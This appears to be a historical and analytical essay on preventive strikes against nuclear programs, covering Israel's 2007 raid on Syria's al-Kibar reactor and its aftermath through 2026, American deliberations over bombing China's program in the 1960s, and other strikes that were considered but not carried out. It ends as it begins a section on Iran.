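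Israel's atomic energy experts estimated that bombing a running reactor so close to the Euphrates could endanger millions of people. Begin had made a similar claim about Baghdad in 1981, which independent specialists thought was greatly exaggerated. The river made contamination a more realistic concern in Syria, but radioactive waste builds up only as a reactor runs, so a reactor bombed days after start-up would contain relatively little. One minister made much the same point in the cabinet, which alarmed his colleagues.

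### Olmert and Barak

That minister was Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and army chief of staff who took over the defense ministry in mid-June. He had no doubt that Israel should destroy the reactor, but he delayed the strike until September. Olmert and most of the military and intelligence chiefs had wanted to strike within weeks.

Barak gave his reasons in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor* (Barak, 2022). On his first day he found two plans ready and thought both were bad. One was a massive air raid, which he nicknamed "Fat Shkedi" after the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi. It would certainly have destroyed the reactor, but Syria could not have ignored it, and war was likely. The other was a much quieter operation that might have left the reactor standing. Barak asked for a plan that would destroy the reactor without starting a war, and kept Fat Shkedi ready in case the secret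 came out.

About a week later Shkedi sketched a smaller air raid for Barak on a paper napkin. When Barak asked why he had not proposed it earlier, Shkedi said he had originally been ordered to prepare something he could carry out immediately. The smaller plan became known as "Lean Shkedi". Yadlin offered another quiet plan, which he thought would take two months to prepare.

In the cabinet on 1 August, a general began to read out the military's recommendation to strike as soon as possible, and Barak ordered him to stop. Olmert took the general's notes and read them aloud himself. Barak's defense is that officers may disagree with their minister but may not bring the cabinet a recommendation he has not seen. Shaul Mofaz, another former army chief, sided with Barak and asked whether Israel was about to repeat the 2006 Lebanon war, which it had entered within hours of a border attack.

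In these meetings, Barak raised the possibility of bombing a running reactor. Makovsky reports that he argued a careful strike soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates. Barak says he only meant that Israel would have found a way to cope if it had discovered the reactor later, and that he never proposed letting the reactor start.

Olmert and Yadlin suspected that Barak had a political motive for urging restraint. An official commission was investigating Olmert's conduct of the Lebanon war. Its final report, expected around the end of the year, might have forced him out and left Barak to take credit for the raid. A poll in mid-June projected that Olmert's party would fall from 29 seats in parliament to 11, while Barak's would rise from 19 to 29. A second Al-Monitor (2018) article found that almost everyone close to the decision remembered Olmert pushing for the attack and Barak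 restraining him. Barak called the charge "complete nonsense", and Shkedi found it hard to believe of a man with Barak's record.

The outcome mostly favors Barak. The plan Israel used did not exist when he took office and was not ready until the end of August. He also says that on 3 August he ordered both quiet plans finished by 1 September, which would have made no sense if he had been waiting for a report due months later. But that was two days after the cabinet row, so the order may have been partly a concession. His delay was also a gamble, because it depended on the experts' assurance that they would know if the reactor was about to start early, and on nobody leaking the secret.

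### The journalist's question

According to Doran, about 2,000 people knew about the reactor by the time of the strike. Olmert had told Washington before he told most of his own ministers, because he thought the ministers were more likely to leak. Those he briefed signed a pledge of secrecy. In early August Dagan reported that Hayden had had to tell British intelligence, and argued that Israel should strike at once. Barak replied that a leak was more likely to come from the people in the room with them. A week later Dagan warned of a leak from an American source, but nothing appeared.

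On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist had asked about a nuclear reactor in Syria. The security cabinet met the next day. Gabi Ashkenazi, the army chief of staff, told the ministers that the air force had to strike that night, before the news broke and Syria could defend the site.

Melman presents the journalist's question as the reason the cabinet met, and repeats a rumor that Dagan had arranged the tip himself to force the ministers to act. Wertman and Barak both say that Olmert had already planned the meeting for 5 September. Barak adds that he and Olmert had always planned to strike within hours of the vote, to avoid a leak. If he is right, the question removed any chance of delay but did not change the date by much.

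The ministers approved the attack with one abstention, by Avi Dichter, the minister of internal security, who wanted the full cabinet to choose the time and method. They left that choice to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. The three stayed behind and chose the Lean Shkedi plan. The aircraft took off that night. Israel kept quiet about the raid, and Syria did not retaliate.

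## Secrecy, retaliation and aftermath at al-Kibar

Israel's ministers approved the strike on al-Kibar expecting to say nothing about it afterward. They hoped Assad would also say little, because Syria could not complain about losing a secret reactor without admitting that it had built one.

### Why silence could work

Syria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement required it to report even the planning of a nuclear facility. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said so in 2008, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Syria had therefore broken the agreement long before it put any fuel in the reactor.

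Meir Dagan, the Mossad's director, argued that if Assad went to war over the reactor, he would expose a treaty violation that even his Russian allies did not know about. Dagan also thought that Assad had always preferred not to confront Israel directly. He therefore predicted, in remarks that Ynet reports, that "Assad would not do anything" if Israel attacked covertly and did not embarrass him.

Israel did not try to hide its role from Assad. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) cites a report that Olmert telephoned Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further attack. Assad knew who had bombed al-Kibar and why, but because Israel made no public claim, he did not have to explain to his army, his public and his allies why he was not retaliating. Yadlin calls this "room for denial".

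In a small raid, four F-15s and four F-16s dropped 17 tons of explosives between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m., after the Israelis had jammed Syria's air defenses. To reduce the risk of escalation, Israel ordered its pilots not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered. Israel had dropped about the same weight of bombs on Osirak in 1981, but in daylight. The bigger difference was that Begin's government announced that attack the next day. Yadlin writes that Israel had decided to stay silent then too, and that Begin changed course, apparently because of the election.

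Announcing the strike was less risky for Begin than it would have been for Olmert. In 1981 Iraq did not border Israel, had no missiles that could reach it, and was already at war with Iran. Syria in 2007 bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. It had also just seen Hezbollah fight Israel to what many in the region considered a victory.

Yadlin also attributes the mild reaction abroad, which he describes as supportive, partly to the silence. He gives three other reasons: North Korea had supplied the reactor, Syria had concealed it from the IAEA, and Israel had told its key allies in advance. Iraq had bought its reactor openly from France and accepted inspections, so Begin would probably have faced more criticism than Olmert even if he had kept quiet.

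### Forecasts of war

CIA analysts expected Assad to fight. Syria had withdrawn its army from Lebanon in 2005 under international pressure, after the murder of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, thought Assad could not survive another humiliation and would start a war "out of weakness". But on 5 September Gabi Ashkenazi, Israel's military chief of staff, told the security cabinet that the strike was unlikely to escalate to war. Yadlin agreed, provided that Israel stayed silent.

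A few hours after the raid, Yadlin reported no sign of a Syrian military response, according to *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*. Ynet reports from leaked documents that Syria put its mobile missiles on high alert, but Assad never fired them. Olmert later told the American congressman John Boehner that such restraint "requires self-discipline". Years afterward, Hayden conceded to Ynet that "Meir was right to think Assad would actually show restraint and not retaliate ..."

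Hayden may have conceded too much, because his analysts were mainly assessing an open American attack by B-2 bombers, while Dagan was forecasting the response to a covert Israeli one. Nobody knows how Assad would have responded to an open attack, since none took place. The closest test came in April 2008, when the United States embarrassed Assad by publishing its evidence and he still did not attack. But seven months had passed since the raid by then, and Assad had less reason to start a war over it after leaving it unanswered for so long.

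Assad showed restraint after the strike, but some of his allies may have planned a covert reprisal. Oleson repeats a report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the Mossad had learned of a plan by Imad Mughniyah, who ran Hezbollah's foreign operations, to avenge the reactor by attacking an Israeli embassy in Baku, Cairo or Amman. A car bomb killed Mughniyah in Damascus on 12 February 2008, and press reports attribute the killing to the Mossad and the CIA. Because the alleged plot would help them justify the killing, the claim needs better support than one magazine's sources.

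### From the first denial to Israel's admission

In its first official statement, Syria said that its air defenses had foiled an Israeli attack and driven the aircraft out of Syrian airspace. It therefore acknowledged that Israeli planes had come, but denied that they had destroyed anything.

Several weeks later Assad gave the BBC a different account, quoted by Al-Bab (2026), a website on Arab politics. He said the Israelis had hit an unfinished building "related to the military", with no people in it and no air defenses. But Oleson cites reports that ten North Korean engineers died in the raid, and others that put the dead at about three dozen.

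Syria did not invite journalists to see the ruins, though doing so would have been an easy way to support Assad's story. According to the IAEA (2011), by the end of October 2007 it had cleared and leveled the site on a large scale and removed or buried what was left of the building. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, said in September 2026 that the Syrians had "very possibly" set off explosions of their own to obstruct an investigation (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

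The United States kept its evidence secret until 24 April 2008. Officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had waited so that Syria would not feel pressed to retaliate. Members of Congress complained about the "veil of secrecy" and the administration's lack of trust in them. By April, CIA analysts had concluded that Assad would not go to war over the raid, which removed the main reason for waiting.

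Washington also had a reason to go public, because it was about to make a nuclear agreement with North Korea and Hayden thought Congress first had to know that North Korea had helped build a reactor in Syria. Israel strongly objected to publishing the photographs, but Hayden went ahead. One official hoped the disclosure would help negotiators get an honest account of North Korea's nuclear dealings, according to an Associated Press story carried by 6abc.

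After that briefing, Israel's role was widely known, but its government still refused to confirm it. Mother Jones' *Operation Orchard* (2008) describes the news blackout that Israel had imposed on the raid. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 21 March 2018, ten and a half years after the raid. By then Assad had spent seven years fighting a civil war and was unlikely to start another war over the reactor.

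The silence gave Syria time to destroy evidence. The IAEA first asked to see the site in 2008, months after Syria had finished bulldozing it.

### What the inspectors found

Syria let inspectors visit al-Kibar for one day, 23 June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. That explanation fits the samples badly, because uranium munitions use depleted uranium, which has a lower share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

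In February 2010 the IAEA still would not rule out a non-nuclear purpose for the building, although it noted that the site had enough pumping capacity to cool a reactor and that Syria had bought large quantities of graphite (IAEA 2010). In May 2011 it judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It cited the building's resemblance to a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor of the alleged size, water connections that could have supported one and did not match Syria's explanation, and samples that indicated a connection to nuclear work. The next month the agency's board voted to find Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

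This was a useful but only partly independent check on the American and Israeli account. The inspectors had their own samples and had seen the pumping equipment, but they also relied on information from governments about a building that no longer existed.

Syria refused for years to give the IAEA access to three other sites that the agency suspected of links to the reactor. Assad's government agreed in 2024, and inspectors took samples at two of the sites in June and at the third in October. Rebels overthrew Assad in December. The IAEA (2025) reported that one site had a large number of processed uranium particles, some of them consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles.

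On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about a site that Assad had never declared. Inspectors went there in August and had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the nuclear material, Grossi says in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The agency also established that Syria had made the fuel at its own plant.

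At al-Kibar, excavators uncovered the cooling system, and the inspectors confirmed on 29 August that it was consistent with a reactor's. Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and was of a type that produces weapons material very efficiently. On 9 September the agency's board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach. There is little doubt left that the building was a reactor, although *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) still quotes the agency's wording as "very likely".

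The CIA's "low confidence" rating of 2007 reflected its failure to find a fuel plant or a reprocessing plant. The new findings show that the fuel plant existed. The IAEA linked one of the three suspected places to "planned reprocessing activities", a phrase that ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) quotes from the agency's report. If Syria had only planned a reprocessing plant, the CIA could not have found one in 2007.

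None of this is direct evidence of a bomb design, and Grossi cautioned that "intentions cannot be judged". The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear proliferation, said the discoveries did not fill the gaps in what is known about reprocessing or North Korea's part in it.

Israel was more worried than the inspectors about what Assad had left behind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching Site 99, a store of material from the al-Kibar project, and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb it again if the material stayed there or if Syria tried to reach it, but an American official said they were never on the verge of doing so. In the summer of 2026 the Israelis detected movement nearby and suspected the new Syrian government of trying to retrieve the uranium,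 perhaps with Turkish help. Washington asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA.

This time a Syrian government was willing to admit what was there, because the regime it had overthrown was responsible. American officials expected the IAEA to remove the material by the end of the year, but Syria has since said it will keep the material in the country under the agency's supervision.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

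Within months of losing Osirak, Iraq set up a secret organization to enrich uranium. Nobody has found a similar effort in Syria after the 2007 raid. According to Axios, several research and storage sites survived the raid but were mostly inactive afterward.

The raid destroyed Syria's only reactor suited to producing plutonium for weapons, after about six years of construction. (Syria also has a miniature research reactor in Damascus, which the IAEA inspects.) But Syria still had some of the materials it would have needed for a second attempt. It had the 73 tons of uranium metal, most of it ready to use, and inspectors also saw a store with large quantities of graphite, as Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports. A shortage of fuel therefore cannot explain why Assad never built another reactor.

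The lack of a supplier is a better explanation. Syria had tried for decades to buy a larger reactor abroad. NTI's *Syria Nuclear Overview* reports that a French firm, Sofratome, withdrew after its studies because Syria could not finance the project, and that a Soviet project begun in 1985 never got past the design stage. North Korea finally supplied a reactor, and Ynet reports that Iranian money helped pay for it. The Mossad's leaders were wrong to conclude in 2006 that Syria was not building a reactor, but they may have been right that Syrians could not build one alone. Iraq, by contrast, had a physicist as able as Jafar and enough engineers to start work on magnets without a foreign partner.

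American officials said in April 2008 that North Korea had given Syria no further nuclear help, at least at that site, according to The Washington Times. Resuming that help would have been risky because Israel had found al-Kibar despite the secrecy, the Americans had published photographs of it, and inspectors were asking to see more.

Syria also lost General Muhammad Suleiman, who had run the project, when he was assassinated at his seaside home near Tartus in August 2008. Oleson says a sniper shot him while he was swimming, but Ynet says he was having dinner. Ynet also says that American diplomatic cables attribute the killing to Israeli naval commandos. Suleiman had told so few people about the project that he would have been hard to replace.

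The civil war, which Yadlin stresses, made rebuilding impossible for a long time, but it began in 2011 and so cannot explain why Assad did nothing visible in the previous three and a half years.

But three and a half years is a short time to judge Assad by. Three and a half years after the Osirak raid, in December 1984, Iraq had an organization and a plan but had not yet separated any uranium. Foreign governments could easily have concluded then that Iraq had given up. Syria had less money, fewer scientists and more inspectors asking questions, so any second attempt would probably have taken longer to show.

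Nobody can separate the effect of the bombs from that of the war. It is also hard to separate the loss of North Korean help from the raid, because the raid led to the exposure that made further help dangerous. Israel's silence may also have mattered. Begin's announcement humiliated Saddam, while Olmert left Assad able to pretend that he had lost nothing important, and a leader who has not been humiliated may feel less need to try again. This is only a guess, because there is just one announced raid and one unannounced raid to compare.

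The hidden uranium is ambiguous as well. Assad may have kept 55 tons of fuel rods behind walls for 17 years because he still hoped to use them, or because he could not get rid of them without admitting what they were for.

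## Detected programs that were not struck

Governments have planned attacks on nuclear programs more often than they have carried out surprise raids like those on Osirak and al-Kibar. The raids alone show how a strike can turn out when conditions are good enough for a government to attempt one, but not how often conditions are that good. Reiter noted in 2005 that confidence in limited strikes rested largely on Osirak, and that there were almost no other examples of even moderate success.

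Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also describes attacks that governments seriously considered and then decided against. The table lists those considered against countries he classifies as not yet having nuclear weapons.

| When | Who considered a strike | Target | Reason for holding back, or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China's nuclear facilities | Expected military costs |
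| 1967 | Egypt | Dimona, Israel | Not given |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | The Y Plant, South Africa | Washington did not agree to help |
| 1982, 1984, 1986–87 | India | Kahuta, Pakistan | Fear of condemnation, among other reasons |
| 1984 | Pakistan | Nuclear installations in India | Not given |
| 1991 | South Korea | Yongbyon, North Korea | Not given |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear facilities | Expected military costs, then an agreement |

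All six target countries eventually built nuclear weapons, although South Africa later gave up its own. Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel bombed, never did. Bombing may not explain the difference, because the two groups probably differed before anyone decided whether to attack. Programs that are spread over several sites or belong to countries able to hit back hard, such as China's, are riskier to bomb and also more likely to succeed if left alone.

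### What Washington knew about China

Mao Zedong authorized a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union aided the program until its agreement with China began to break down in 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American response from declassified papers, many of which appear in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001).

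By 1963 American intelligence knew that China's nuclear program existed and where several of its main sites were. Pilots from Taiwan, which the rival Chinese Nationalist government ruled, flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland. Corona spy satellites completed 24 successful missions between January 1961 and June 1963, compared with two before 1961.

American analysts wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' had. When a U-2 photographed a complex at Baotou in March 1963, they took it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. It was a fuel plant that made a uranium compound used in enrichment. They also knew about an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but American arms control officials thought it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages it would need to produce weapons-grade uranium. The plant was months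 away from producing enough for a bomb. Taiwan's intelligence service believed in 1963 that Lanzhou was already running, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken this seriously.

The mistake about plutonium also distorted forecasts of when China would test a bomb. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and analysts judged that the site could be ready within two months. They still concluded that China would not test before the end of the year, because they thought Baotou could not have made enough plutonium by then. On 15 October, after restudying the evidence, CIA scientists predicted a test "within the next six to eight months." China tested a bomb the next day. Radioactive debris from the explosion showed that the bomb had used uranium-235.

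### Kennedy's options

In January 1963, McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Foster spoke of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing disguised as a mistake.

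The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might make China sign a nuclear test ban. The options in their reply of 29 April 1963 included diplomacy, propaganda, a naval blockade, sabotage or invasion by the Nationalists, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites, and a tactical nuclear strike on one target. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, advised that using overt force was "unrealistic". China might sign a treaty under attack and then break it. If the United States acted alone, it also had to expect retaliation and would find the attack hard to justify abroad.

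On 31 July an assistant secretary of defense, William Bundy, asked the Chiefs for a plan to bomb the nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. The plan they finished in mid-December required many sorties, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Eight F-16s were enough for Osirak, where Israel had only one building to destroy.

Covert action looked easier to deny. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed commando raids with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials thought it feasible. Kennedy did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, which he said had been "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". Chiang and the CIA's director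 agreed to set up a joint group to study the idea.

That autumn a Nationalist crew tried and failed to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou. The Americans wanted to know whether the reactor they suspected was there was already running, because that would have ruled out an attack. Baotou in fact had no reactor. Begin later applied the same deadline to Osirak, deciding that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up.

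The Joint Chiefs' bombing plan and the group set up with Taiwan show serious planning, although McGeorge Bundy in 1988 described the discussions of preventive action as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." It is much less clear whether Kennedy would have approved an attack.

### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy's advisers wanted Soviet help because China was still formally a Soviet ally, even though the two governments had quarreled. The Joint Chiefs wrote that if the United States bombed the Chinese sites, Soviet cooperation could be the difference between "escalation and quick acquiescence".

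At lunch on 17 May 1963, McGeorge Bundy offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a private exchange of views on China. Dobrynin complained instead about the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO missile force that would have given West Germany a say in using nuclear weapons. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then wrote a paper outlining steps that began with Soviet persuasion of China and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the missile force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

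In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or "accept U.S. action". Burr and Richelson think Kennedy had military action in mind, while Lawrence Freedman thinks he had no specific idea and was not really pressing for a strike.

Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because the countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson suggest that he also could not risk being caught plotting against a fellow communist state. Bundy tried again in September 1964, but Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for his government.

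### Robert Johnson's case against a strike

Until late 1963 no civilian official had analyzed a strike in detail. The task went to Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, who first asked how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could strike China, but China could not strike the United States, so its leaders would have good reason to stay cautious and would want the bomb mainly to deter an attack. He did worry that neighboring countries might feel pressure to accommodate China, and he recommended reassuring them.

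In April 1964 he finished a second study, on ways to attack the program. An American air attack would need too many sorties. Taiwan could not mount its own air raid, and the United States could not convincingly hide any help it gave. The CIA had no agents in China able to attack the sites. A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs could do great damage to a plant but not destroy it, and if several plants mattered, the teams would have to hit them at almost the same time.

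Johnson thought the main benefit of a successful strike would be to remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know about every important site. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses, so the attack would delay its program by perhaps four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought the danger was too small to justify these risks, except possibly if China had already committed major aggression.

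His warning about unknown targets was more accurate than he realized. He thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. By April another complex, at Jiuquan, had made the first nuclear components for the bomb. Destroying Baotou alone would not have prevented the test, but bombing Lanzhou as well would still have cut off material for later bombs.

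George Rathjens, an arms control official, criticized Johnson's analysis in December 1964. He argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that Johnson had given too little weight to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in the near term. India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 gives Rathjens some support, although nobody can know whether India would have held back if China's program had been delayed a few years.

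### Why the United States held back

After Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, the decision fell to Lyndon Johnson. On 15 September 1964 his main advisers met at the State Department and agreed that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. Johnson approved their recommendations the same day. None of them knew that Chinese workers had assembled the test bomb on 19 August.

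President Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid war with China before the election. The campaign made him less willing to strike, whereas Begin's approaching election in 1981 may have made him more willing. But the election probably wasn't decisive for Johnson. After winning, he still rejected proposals to attack China's nuclear facilities, including calls from Taiwan, and he limited the bombing of North Vietnam to avoid war with China. The evidence on Robert Johnson's influence is thinner. A summary of his conclusions reached the president in May, but the archives don't show whether the president saw the full study.

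Burr and Richelson also document an open and covert publicity campaign that American officials began in 1962 to make a Chinese nuclear test seem less impressive. The CIA prepared articles for foreign newspapers to print without naming their source. In September 1964 the State Department announced that a test might be near, which made it less of a surprise.

Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that the officials who expected a cautious China were much closer to the truth than Kennedy. The record after 1964 mostly supports this view, although China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969. During that crisis, Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities, which it had refused to discuss with Harriman six years earlier. China had nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack the facilities.

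### Pakistan in the 1980s

Indian leaders knew about Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta and, according to Fuhrmann, sought to destroy it in a joint operation with Israel. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi pursued the idea in 1982 and 1984, and approved one plan but called off the raid at the last minute. Her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, pursued the idea again in 1986 and 1987.

Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared "the international community would condemn us" if India attacked Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. They also had reason to fear Pakistan, whose officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis. An exchange of such raids could have hurt India more than Pakistan, because India had running reactors, including some at Trombay on the edge of Bombay, and a direct hit on one could have released radioactive material. Fuhrmann thinks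 an Indian attack might well have led to war. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

When Israel struck Iraq and Syria, neither country had a realistic way to answer with an air raid on Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, although Syria could have fired missiles at Israeli cities.

### North Korea in 1994

The crisis over North Korea began when the IAEA found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants and wanted special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American secretary of defense in 1994, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the program. Any American attack would probably have needed the cooperation of South Korea, which had itself considered raiding the Yongbyon site as early as 1991.

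The United States was able to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but could not have protected Seoul, South Korea's capital, from retaliatory artillery fire. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint partly to the expected military consequences. North Korea could retaliate without a nuclear weapon, so evidence that it was seeking one did not make an attack any safer.

The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for energy aid. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Those twelve years without a test were longer than the delay Robert Johnson expected from bombing China's program, although the agreement may not have been the only reason for them. The agreement also had a large gap, since North Korea helped Syria begin building al-Kibar before the deal broke down.

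### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

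The finding about deterrence is hard to reconcile with China, North Korea and Pakistan, and with Fuhrmann's own explanations of those cases. The choice of outcome to test may explain part of the conflict. If a test counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, it treats Kennedy in 1963 the same as Begin in 1981. Such a test can show what makes leaders consider bombing, but not what then stops them. Leaders who fear a rival enough to plan an attack may still cancel it because of the likely consequences.

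The estimated effect of past conflict is also imprecise. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and got the same coefficient as Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict very probably raises the chance of an attack.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that those in peacetime delayed the target's program only modestly. Attacks during wars did worse, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came well before the threat was imminent, when they were hardest to justify under international law. Yadlin described the same dilemma about timing from an attacker's side.

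Of the sixteen attacks, those that Fuhrmann describes against countries without nuclear weapons targeted only four programs, those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several were repeat attacks on the same target. British commandos, Allied bombers and saboteurs all went after Germany's supply of heavy water from one plant in Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. Only a handful of the attacks took place outside a war, and only Osirak and al-Kibar came as a complete surprise. With so few peacetime cases, reclassifying Osirak from "delayed the program" to "made it worse", as Reiter would, could change the conclusion about peacetime strikes.

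The list of attacks that governments considered but did not carry out is even less reliable, because it depends on which governments kept records and later released them. The American plans against China first became public in 1988, and Robert Johnson's main study of an attack was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote. The list also depends on judgments about which plans were serious, and Bundy's description of 1963 shows that even participants can disagree about that.

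### What the struck states had in common

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one reactor, and neither was close to having a bomb. China had several sites, and American analysts did not know what some of them did. Israel also had less reason to fear retaliation, because Iraq had little means of hitting back and Israel's intelligence chiefs predicted that Assad would choose not to. No American official could predict with much confidence that China or North Korea would not retaliate.

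Attacking a large rival that already has nuclear weapons would resemble the Israeli cases even less. According to Fuhrmann's survey, some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders seriously considered bombing China in 1969, but neither government attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq was already under attack, and the missiles missed.

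Cross-national research described by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to building a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) reports that Iran's ability to quickly build a weapon did not deter Israel and the United States.

In 1964, Robert Johnson could regard a Chinese bomb as tolerable partly because China could not strike the United States. He still thought possible reprisals against Taiwan and American bases were a strong reason not to attack. Chinese nuclear missiles can now reach American cities, so an American president considering a strike on a Chinese data center, as some AI strategists propose, would face a much greater risk than the one Johnson thought too high.

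## Iran in 2025 and 2026: strikes on a dispersed program

Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactor sites during their war of 1980 to 1988, and Iran revived its nuclear program midway through the war. In June 1988 the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Mohsen Rezaei, wrote in a letter that Iran could not win within five years without more resources, including the ability to make "a significant quantity of laser and nuclear weapons". Zimmt (2026) quotes the letter in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

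### A program built to survive bombing

Iran relied mainly on centrifuges and spread the work over several sites. By 2025 it had underground enrichment halls at Natanz, a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and a uranium-processing complex with a network of tunnels at Isfahan. Cook (2026) points out in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that burying the sites made them harder to bomb and to spy on.

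Osirak was probably only one reason for this design. Iran could also buy centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, and Iranians remembered being bombed by Iraq. But the design addressed the weakness that Israel had exploited in 1981 and 2007, since no single building was essential to the program.

Iranian planners also counted on a split between their two enemies. Zimmt writes that for years they thought Israel wanted to attack but lacked the means to do enough damage, while the United States had the means but did not want another war in the Middle East. Only American bombers could carry the GBU-57, a bomb designed to destroy deeply buried targets. It weighs about 30,000 pounds, almost as much as all sixteen bombs Israel dropped on Osirak. In 2012 Ehud Barak, still Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its centrifuges would be too well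 protected for Israel to stop alone. This was a new kind of deadline for the Begin Doctrine, based on the depth of the target instead of the date a reactor would start.

### The case for attacking in June 2025

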